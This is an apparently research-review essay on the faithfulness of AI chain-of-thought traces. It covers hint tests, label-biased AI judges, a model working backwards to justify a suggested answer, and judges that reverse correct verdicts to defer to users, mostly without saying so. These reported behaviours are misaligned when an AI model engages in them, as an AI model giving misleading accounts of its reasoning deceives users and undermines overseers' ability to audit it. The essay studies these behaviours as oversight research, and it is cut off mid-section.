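The GPT results are the most worrying for people who use these models now. GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The summarizer may explain some of this. The replication had no raw traces for eighteen of the thirty models, including every GPT and Gemini model and the newest Claude models, so the judge used the trace summary and the visible answer. GPT-5.6 may therefore have acknowledged hints in text that OpenAI didn't release. That would matter to a researcher studying the model, but ordinary users see only the summary and the answer, which usually didn't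 mention the hint.

An automated research system ran most of the replication, and its human author was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were right.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The replication could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than they had reported, and nobody has explained why. It also acknowledged the hints far more often, which seems to be partly due to the choice of judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored R1's traces as much more faithful than the 39% reported in 2025, while Claude 3 Opus, a model closer in age to the original study, scored the same traces near 39%.

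One of R1's answers shows how two judges can disagree about the same text. The question describes an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, understanding that this will kill her. R1's trace repeatedly supports option C, that her doctors should respect her refusal. It also keeps returning to leaked grading code that gives the answer as B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. At one point the trace settles on B because of the code, but it ends on C. R1 then answers B, with a rationale that cites the woman's age and isolation and never mentions the code.

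Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as acknowledging the hint, since R1's reasoning had favoured C and R1 cited the code in the trace when it switched. Claude 3 Opus did not count it, because R1 argued in the trace against relying on the code. Opus 4.8's reading seems better. A careful human would also have noticed the code in the trace, but could not have detected it from the rationale.

Judges also disagree systematically. In *Lie to Me*, Young ran hint tests on twelve open-weight models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with R1 at 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which probably raised the rates. Acknowledgment depended on the type of hint but hardly on model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from unauthorized access, but only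 35.5% of the hints that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, then applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces from those tests. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three AI judges to check the traces the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgment in 69.7%. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the search and panel, but seventh by Sonnet.

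The methods differed most on hints from a professor. The search and panel passed 97.3% of the 2,034 traces with these hints, and Sonnet passed 53.9%. The search and panel passed 883 traces that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only 2 that the search and panel failed. So the traces nearly always mention the professor, and the methods differ on whether the model treated the professor's opinion as a reason.

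Even a bare mention of a possible influence is quite useful to someone auditing a verdict. If the Norvale trace mentions the lobbying, even to dismiss it, the reader has reason to be suspicious of the score. By this looser standard, many open-weight models do fairly well, and the pessimism of 2025 seems overdone.

Models often mention a hint in the trace but not in the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and final answers separately for hint-related words, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The most extreme case was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, whose traces contained the words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did.

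The 55.4% is probably somewhat too high, because Young's list included ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. Even so, readers who see only a rationale evidently miss most of the acknowledgments that models write down.

### A model that worked backwards

Hint tests detect an influence by comparing answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, a method that maps how a model's internal features contribute to one another and to its output.

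Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem that was too hard for it, along with a suggested answer of 4. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Internally, it started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to get the cosine it needed. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, adds that the suggested answer was wrong. Without the suggestion, the model guessed but wrote that it had used a calculator.

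The model worked backward from the answer to produce steps that look like evidence for it. A reader with a calculator would have caught the false cosine. A model scoring the op-ed could similarly settle on a 3 and then look for enough objections to justify it, but no calculation can determine how many points the op-ed should lose for lacking a comparison town.

This example involves one problem and one small model that wasn't trained as a reasoning model, so it shows that working backwards can happen but not how common it is. Some broader evidence suggests that a hint can take effect early. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several families of models, and the classifiers could predict that a model would rationalize the hinted answer before it had written any of its trace.

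The same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could also misdescribe its methods when nothing was at stake. It correctly added 36 and 59, partly by using remembered approximations, such as the rough sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. But when someone asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits from column to column, as taught in school.

### When Grok 4 showed what it was doing

A trace sometimes reveals an influence that the answer doesn't show. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) described asking Grok 4, a reasoning model released in July 2025 by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The prompt required a one-word answer and didn't mention Musk. The trace included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and showed Grok searching his posts on X for the relevant words. Grok then answered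 "Israel".

According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, a report from the news agency AFP, Grok also looked up Musk's posts when asked whether humans should colonize Mars, and gave his opinion as its main response. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a more explicit trace, which included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

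Readers learned from Grok's trace that Musk's opinions had played a part in its answer. They found this within a day or two of the release, and nobody had to plant a hint. A one-word answer alone would not have revealed it, and neither would Grok's standing instructions, which didn't mention Musk. On 15 July xAI confirmed the behaviour. It said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so had looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs.

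This is the best real example in favour of the second premise, but Grok had to search for Musk's latest views, and the interface displayed the search. A word already in the prompt can affect an answer without a search, and so could Musk's opinions if a model had absorbed them in training. In either case, there might be nothing for a user to notice.

It's also unclear how much the search changed the answer. Willison noted another user's run in which Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". That might suggest Musk's posts made the difference, but Grok's answers vary from run to run. Although the trace revealed a suspicious source, measuring its effect would have required comparing many runs with and without the search, which nobody did.

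### The objection that hint tests are unfair

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests make traces look much worse than they are. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a single line of text, so it always leaves something out. In their view, a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, much as a short account of a decision can be true without listing every factor. They offer three kinds of evidence, mostly from small models (three to eight billion parameters), with follow-up tests on two larger ones.

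They argue first that other tests give different results from the hint test. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have been contributing something. This happened for more than 20% of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In a second test, they made the model unlearn individual steps. For one model, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way passed.

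Next, they tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the probability that at least one trace in a batch of $k$ would mention it. With a professor's hint and batches of 16, the probability was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They conclude that many of the omissions come from compression, since the models were able to mention the hint.

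This second argument is weak. If a share $r$ of a model's traces mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ traces does is about

$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

With $r$ at 10% and $k$ at 16, the figure is 81%. It always rises with $k$ unless $r$ is zero, so the rise doesn't explain why the other traces omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curve stayed nearly flat for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, and they take this as a sign of a real difference between types of hint. But a very small $r$ would also produce a flat curve. Someone who asks for a critique usually gets only one trace, so with $r$ at 10%, their chance of seeing the hint mentioned is 10%.

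The third argument is the most interesting. Zaman and Srivastava split the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. Write $x$ for the plain question and $x_h$ for the question with the hint, $c$ for the trace the model writes without the hint and $c_h$ for the trace it writes with it, and $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

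$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is removed from the question but the trace that the model wrote under its influence is kept. Suppose this probability is 10% with the plain question and its normal trace. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, and swapping in only the trace written with the hint raises it to 35%, then the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the traces carried part of the hint's influence even though none of them mentioned it.

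The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint often nudges the reasoning as the model writes, rather than fixing the answer in advance and leaving the trace to rationalize it. It also suggests that models leave the hint out of the trace because they write sentences that help them with the task, and mentioning the hint may not help.

Zaman and Srivastava's AI judge was poor at recognizing when a trace acknowledged the hint, a technical problem that affects all three arguments. By their own count, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did mention it. They repeated the first set of tests using only traces with no hint-related words, and their findings held up.

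"Unfaithful" is too broad a word for a trace that omits a hint. Such a trace may still have helped to produce the answer, and every step in it may have mattered. But the second premise requires the trace to be complete, so calling it "incomplete" instead concedes that the premise fails. The mediation result may even make things worse for an auditor. If a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, a reader can check steps that did lead to the answer and still not know why the model wrote those steps and not others.

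Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They also consider whether this standard is too strict, since people misdescribe their own reasoning too. They answer that in serious matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while people often rely on traces without checking them. That seems right, though it's a reason to check traces rather than ignore them.

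### What silence about the lobbyist implies

The Norvale trace lists a missing comparison town, inflation and the differences between the two towns. It doesn't mention that the author is a cycling lobbyist. How much this omission should reassure the reader depends on how often a model swayed by the author's job would have mentioned that job in its trace.

Suppose the word "lobbyist" affected the score in 300 of 1,000 critiques like this one. That number is invented but plausible, since labels naming an author or a date can sway AI judges without being mentioned. If such influences appear in the trace 25% of the time, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints, then 225 of the 300 traces will omit the influence. The 700 traces where the word had no effect won't show one either. Of the 925 traces that show no influence, 225, or 24%, will therefore have a hidden one, which is barely below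 the reader's starting estimate of 30%. If such influences appear in the trace 75% of the time, as they did for R1 in Young's tests, the share falls to 75 out of 775, or about 10%.

The more pessimistic figure is probably closer for this op-ed. A low score for a weak argument is easy to defend, so the word "lobbyist" would act much like a hint that points to the right answer, the kind models acknowledge least. If the reader has only a summary of the trace, the lack of any mention of the word is even weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the summarizer may have dropped the remark. The acknowledgment rates also come from exam questions, so they probably won't carry over exactly to scores for op-eds.

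None of this weakens the three objections. The op-ed lacks a comparison town, whatever led the model to notice it. But the score is in doubt, because those objections fit a 4 about as well as a 3, and a reader could not learn from the trace that a single word had made the difference.

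## AI judges swayed by author and date labels they never mention

Op-eds, unlike exam questions, have no right answers, so researchers test the second premise on AI judges by changing a label instead of planting a wrong answer. A judge compares two texts, one labeled "written in 2025" and the other "written in 1950", and then compares them again with the labels swapped. Since the texts stay the same, the labels must be the cause if verdicts systematically follow them. In several experiments the labels did sway verdicts, often by a lot, and the judges rarely mentioned this in their rationales. There is less evidence about reasoning traces, because most of these judges wrote only a short rationale after choosing.

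### Two measures

The verdict shift rate is how far verdicts move when only a cue changes. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales or traces that mention the cue as a reason. Here are invented results for a judge that compared ten pairs of op-eds under both arrangements and wrote a rationale each time:

| Pairs | Text 1 "new", text 2 "old" | Text 1 "old", text 2 "new" | Rationales citing the date |
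|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Text 1 wins | Text 1 wins | 1 of 8 |
| 5–6 | Text 2 wins | Text 2 wins | 0 of 4 |
| 7–9 | Text 1 wins | Text 2 wins | 1 of 6 |
| 10 | Text 2 wins | Text 1 wins | 0 of 2 |

Text 1 wins seven times out of ten when it has the "new" label and five times when it has the "old" one. The verdict shift rate is the difference:

$$70\% - 50\% = 20 \text{ points}$$

Two of the 20 rationales cite the date, so the cue acknowledgment rate is 10%.

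The 20-point shift is a net figure. Four verdicts changed, three in favour of the "new" text and one against it, leaving a net change of two. Using the net figure helps because a judge that changes its verdicts at random will do so in both directions. But the share of verdicts that changed, here 40%, is always at least as large as the net shift and may be much larger.

The acknowledgment rate is also easy to misread because it counts every rationale, including those for pairs where the label made no difference. A hint test counts only the cases where the hint changed the answer. A judge that cited the date exactly when it changed the verdict would score 40% here, but 100% if the rate counted only changed verdicts.

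### Dates, authors and education

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether date labels sway GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. When the first answer was labelled "new" and the second "old", GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of pairs. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first in 42%. None of its rationales mentioned the date.

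Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six models and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Two models often mentioned the date when judging factual answers: Gemma 3 in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. They may have been fairly open about the date, since they mentioned it more often than the net shift would require, but the published averages don't show whether they did so in the cases where the date decided the verdict.

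When judging stories, the judges almost never mentioned the labels. This table gives each judge's shift in points, with its acknowledgment rate in brackets. Positive shifts favour stories labelled as new, human-written or by an educated author.

| Judge | New or old | Human or AI | Educated or uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
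| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points mean that swapping the dates changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts. Its verdicts depended mostly on the date labels, which its rationales never mentioned.

Across all labels and judges, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers and 23 for stories, but the average acknowledgment rate was 10% for factual answers and only 2% for stories. Perhaps models cite a label when doing so sounds reasonable, which would mean that their rationales tend to omit the influences that are hardest to defend. An author's education, for example, sounds like a better reason to trust an explanation of how something works than to prefer a story. Qwen3 mentioned education in 76%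 of its rationales for factual answers but in only 13% of those for stories, where the label moved its verdicts by 74 points.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the judge, either. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen3 in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and 3 points. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them. The paper doesn't explain how mentions were counted, which could affect the intermediate rates but would hardly affect the many rates of zero.

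People respond to labels too, though less strongly than models in the one direct comparison here. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Evaluators chose which version better matched the intended style. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 64.1% when they were reversed, a shift of 34.3 points. The shift for 556 people was 13.7 points. Haverals and Martin also report that evaluators treated the same features as strengths or weaknesses depending on the label. Someone auditing a critique may therefore find that its stated reasons refer to real features of the text, even though the label determined whether those features were praised or criticized.

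These experiments all used pairs, but the Norvale reader wants a score for a single text. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score single abstracts with and without an invented CV or a famous name attached. These additions also changed the scores, though less for the smaller models than for the larger ones.

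### Reasons written after the verdict

Both studies by Marioriyad and his co-authors call the judges' reasons a chain of thought, but those reasons are rationales for a choice already made. The prompt required the number of the better text first and then a brief reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice.

This is the main limit on what the label studies can show about traces. The judges were also older, non-reasoning models. A reasoning model would write at length before choosing, and might notice the label, decide whether it mattered and write that down.

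The result applies directly, though, to readers who see only a rationale. If a judge's rationales never mention the word "lobbyist", whether or not the word lowered the score, readers can't tell from the omission whether it did.

### A person from China

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, later published in Science Advances) tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, alongside Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 and added a very short explanation. It rated each statement once with no author named and nine times with a different author, such as "a person from China" or another AI, which made 192,000 assessments across the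 four models.

With no author named, the average ratings were all above 90%. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news item about the study, describes this as a high level of agreement among the four models' evaluations. But the ratings measure how far the models agreed with the statements, not with each other. Two models could both average 90% and still disagree about which statements deserved lower ratings.

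Ratings fell in all four models when the author was labelled "a person from China". DeepSeek-R1's fell most, by 6 points out of 100 overall and by 24 points on politics and international relations. Grok 2's fell by 14 points on those topics and o3-mini's by less than 3. The label had no effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was labelled Chinese.

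Germani and Spitale analysed the ratings statistically but discussed the explanations only through selected examples. In one, DeepSeek-R1 rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it was labelled as written by "a person" and 0% when the label was "a person from China". Both its explanation and its trace attributed the 0% to the expectation that a Chinese author would support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly cut its rating of a statement favouring universal public healthcare from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American, and explained that it didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models rate a statement against the view expected of someone from the author's country.

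In these examples, the models openly mentioned the label. But these are extreme cases. A model would struggle to justify a 0% for a reasonable statement without mentioning the author, but it could lower a score by 3 points without doing so. The examples can't show how often the explanations for ordinary shifts mention nationality, although this could be counted from the study's public dataset, which includes the explanations and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models were also rating whether they agreed with a position, not whether an argument for it was sound.

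### Reasoning models as judges

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with a similar cue in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. They falsely told AI judges that most people favoured the wrong answer. On one set of paired responses, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, fell from 70% to 25%, so reasoning may have helped a little.

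DeepSeek-R1 usually did better with factual multiple-choice questions, but a false appeal to authority lowered its accuracy in chemistry from 91% to 78%. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the majority-opinion experiment the same model scored 76% in chemistry before any cue was added. Its accuracy could evidently differ by 15 points between experiments without a cue. The fall from 73% to 37% is too large to dismiss as variation of this kind.

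Wang and colleagues also read some of the traces. In their examples, DeepSeek-R1 begins with its own assessment, then considers the claim about majority opinion and gradually revises its criteria until they support the majority. A careful reader could notice this. As with the Taiwan example, though, a few traces are not enough to estimate an acknowledgment rate.

Peer review is closer to judging an op-ed. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing only the author's name and university. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored the same accepted paper higher under a stronger university in 22.7% of comparisons and higher under a weaker one in 9.8%. The scores tied in the rest. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs leaned the same way, by about 4 points. (Human reviewers have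 this bias too. *Prestige over merit* (2025) calls institutional prestige the most consistently documented advantage of its kind.)

Some of the AI reviews openly mentioned the authors' university. One read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Others mentioned the university neutrally or raised it as a concern. Macharla Vasu and colleagues don't report how often each kind of comment appeared.

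They did find that a label can have an effect even when the score stays the same. They kept the review text fixed and looked at the probability the model gave to each possible score $r_i$, then calculated the expected score:

$$\sum_i r_i \, P(r_i)$$

The small model Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same score under both university labels 94% of the time, but its expected score was higher for the stronger university in 69% of comparisons and for the weaker one in 27%. A difference of 0.01 is enough to count, so these percentages show the direction of the effect, not that it is large.

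*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of written reasoning, though it tested decisions about applicants rather than arguments. Seven models, including QwQ-32B, decided on job, loan and university applications. An automated system proposed factors that might affect the decisions, made two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and checked whether the decisions changed. It then checked whether the models' reasoning cited the factor. Even dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as citing it.

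In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Claude never mentioned religion in its reasoning. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

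QwQ-32B's reasoning also left out factors that affected its decisions. When hiring, the model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points and Black applicants by about 5, usually without citing either factor. But Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that the model didn't mention, so they discarded the many factors that it cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions. Their study therefore shows that written reasoning can leave out a small bias, but not that it usually does.

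The loan example matters most for the Norvale reader. Someone could confirm the debt ratio without knowing that religion had determined whether it was treated as disqualifying or acceptable.

### Deference to users and earlier verdicts

People who ask for a critique often reveal what they hope to hear. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2023 that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when users said they had written it or liked it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. Someone who pastes in the Norvale op-ed and adds "I love this piece" also gives the AI a cue.

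Users can also push back after the verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight ordinary models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model another model's argument for a different answer. GPT-4.1 switched to the opposing answer 36.2% of the time when the argument came as a reply from the user, and 26.5% of the time when it judged the two answers side by side. When its first answer had been right, it switched 23.5% of the time after a user's reply and 13.4% of the time when judging side by side. Seven of the eight models yielded more to a user's reply than in the side-by-side comparison.

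A full argument persuaded the models 56.1% of the time on average, while the unsupported assertion "The answer should be C" succeeded 84.5% of the time. The second figure may overstate how easily the models were swayed, because a model could reasonably treat that sentence as an instruction.

Kim and Khashabi report that the models then seldom apologized and would "warp or discard their original reasoning" to fit the user's answer, which is more troubling for an auditor. If a user says the Norvale op-ed deserves a 7, the model might raise its score and give new reasons that don't include the user's request.

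An earlier verdict can have the same effect on much newer models. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges of whether another AI had completed a computer task. The judges could run code and inspect the files themselves. Adding one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge otherwise got right. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

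The judges' written reasons varied a lot. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database, then failed the work and wrote that it deferred to the expert, which made the influence obvious. Another confirmed that all 21 files were in the new folders, then failed the work because some of the placements were "debatable". A third marked the work down for lacking "meaningful" editing commands, which the task had not required.

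The last two cases are worse for a reader than if the judge had simply left the note unmentioned, because the judge raised an objection prompted by the note, and the reader would then spend time assessing it on its merits. In 67% to 75% of the wrongly overturned verdicts, the Claude judges had reached the correct conclusion before reversing it. These reversals include both open deference and quiet reweighing of the evidence, so the percentages don't measure how often the judges acknowledged the note.

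### When a label is evidence

Brown and colleagues found that a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews reduced helpful changes of verdict as well as harmful ones. Without it, the expert's note led Sonnet 4.6 to overturn 18% of its correct verdicts, and to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts when the note was right. The instruction cut the harmful changes to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. About a third of the helpful changes came from a better investigation, which is what a second opinion should prompt.

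So a label can be evidence about part of an argument. An author's expertise can bear on whether a factual premise is true. If Norvale's auditor reports that takings rose 9%, that is better evidence of the rise than an anonymous writer's report. But who reported the rise has no bearing on whether it shows that the closure helped.

Some invented numbers show how little difference the auditor should make. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the closure helped if the 9% figure is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The first chance is low because there is no comparison town. If the judge is 70% sure of an anonymous writer's figure and 90% sure of the auditor's, the overall chances that the closure helped are:

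$$\text{anonymous writer: } 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 27\%$$

$$\text{auditor: } 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 29\%$$

Trusting the premise much more raises confidence in the conclusion by only two points, because the premise supports it only weakly. If the auditor also believes that the closure helped, that may be another reason to think so, since auditors may know things they haven't written down. But then the reader is relying on the auditor's word, and the op-ed's argument is as weak as before.

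By this standard, Marioriyad and colleagues go too far in treating all their labels as irrelevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't check every fact has some reason to prefer an expert's answer to one from an unknown source. GPT-4o's 18-point shift between the expert and unknown-source labels is therefore partly defensible. Its 16-point preference for newer stories is not defensible, nor is marking down a statement about Taiwan because of the author's nationality.

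The second premise requires the judge to name even legitimate influences, but GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label. The label in that experiment was made up, and a reader who knew this could have corrected for it only if the rationale had shown that the label mattered.

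## Whether the verdict depends on the written steps

A trace could name every influence on a verdict and still have played no part in producing it. The case for trust therefore needs its third premise, that the verdict depends on the written steps, so different steps would have led to a different verdict. Experiments have found anything from almost no dependence to a great deal, largely according to how hard the task is for the model. Scoring a short op-ed is probably easy for a current model, so the score may depend little on the trace, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

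### Accurate but idle, silent but influential

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied about the simplest case in which a trace can be accurate and still do nothing. They trained very small models on sums with one intermediate step, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97 (so −1 becomes 96):

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

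Every line is right, but the text would look the same whether the model got the 96 from the middle step or worked it out from the original sum. To tell these apart, the researchers changed the middle step. If it becomes 50 − 19, a model that uses the step will answer 31, while one that ignores it will still answer 96. Models trained on clean examples used the step, but those whose training examples had enough random errors in it learned to ignore it, presumably because it was no longer a reliable guide to the answer.

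Conversely, a trace can leave out an important influence and still largely determine the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and tracked how likely the model was to give its final answer after each step of the trace. In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the hinted answer became steadily more likely as the trace went on, even though the trace never mentioned the hint. But in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the hinted answer to science questions was likely from the start and stayed that way, even when the trace acknowledged the hint.

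In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, the professor hints also worked partly through traces that never mentioned the hints. The word "lobbyist" could likewise lower the score by making the model look harder for flaws.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that Turpin's 2023 experiments in effect ruled out the simplest picture of a reasoning model, in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer. Biasing features in the prompt changed the answers without appearing in the traces, so the prompt must also affect the answer directly.

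Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give definitions that separate the two routes. Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer. A trace is sufficient if somebody who knows only the trace has little doubt about the answer:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the Norvale trace leaves a 3 and a 5 equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it leaves no doubt about the 3, the entropy is 0. The researchers measure this by showing the trace to a second model and checking how much probability that model assigns to the answer. The test is easy to pass, since any trace that ends "so 3 out of 10" should do so.

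By their definition, a trace $C$ is complete if the prompt $P$ gives almost no further information about the answer $A$ once the trace is known, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.

A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer. No amount of reading can establish this, because it concerns what the model would have done with a different trace. One of their measures therefore stops the model from consulting its trace when it answers, and compares the probabilities of each answer $a$ with and without it:

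$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a p(a \mid P, C) \, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid P, C)}{p(a \mid P)}$$

Suppose the model gives the op-ed a 3 with probability 80% and a 6 with probability 20% when it has the trace, and that these probabilities are reversed without it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. It would be 0 if the trace made no difference.

Jia and colleagues tried this measure on two open-weight models and concluded that it is unreliable. Among science questions where a hint had changed the answer, 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 54.3% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yet Qwen's traces scored as less necessary. Another of their measures, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of the trace, ranked Qwen higher. But the first measure may have been right. Acknowledging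 a hint is a sign of completeness, and by their own account a trace can be complete without being necessary. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 relied on their traces unusually heavily.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

Most experiments in this area build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023). The researchers tested a model that predated reasoning models and whose traces averaged only four sentences. They cut off each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at that point. Compared with having no trace, the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions.

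The researchers also inserted mistakes into the trace. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer of 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

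Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from the extra computing time. Rewording the trace also made little difference, so its exact wording didn't seem to carry hidden information that the model used. Less encouragingly, larger models depended less on their traces in most of the tasks.

The task most similar to judging arguments was a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam. Written reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting the reasoning short changed the answers more than in any other task except algebra. The reasoning must have introduced errors nearly as often as it corrected them, so a verdict can evidently depend on the written steps without being much more accurate because of them.

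A model can follow a bad trace even when it doesn't need a trace to reach its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small non-reasoning models on four tasks. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, spotting anachronisms, the models hardly needed their traces, but substituting a trace with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer changed more than half of each model's answers.

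An experimenter who planted a false objection in the Norvale trace might see the score fall and conclude that the model relies on its objections, even though the same model might have given a 3 with no trace.

### Harder tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how the role of the trace changes with difficulty. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They planted an error in one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. They counted a continuation as following the planted error if it reached a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that did.

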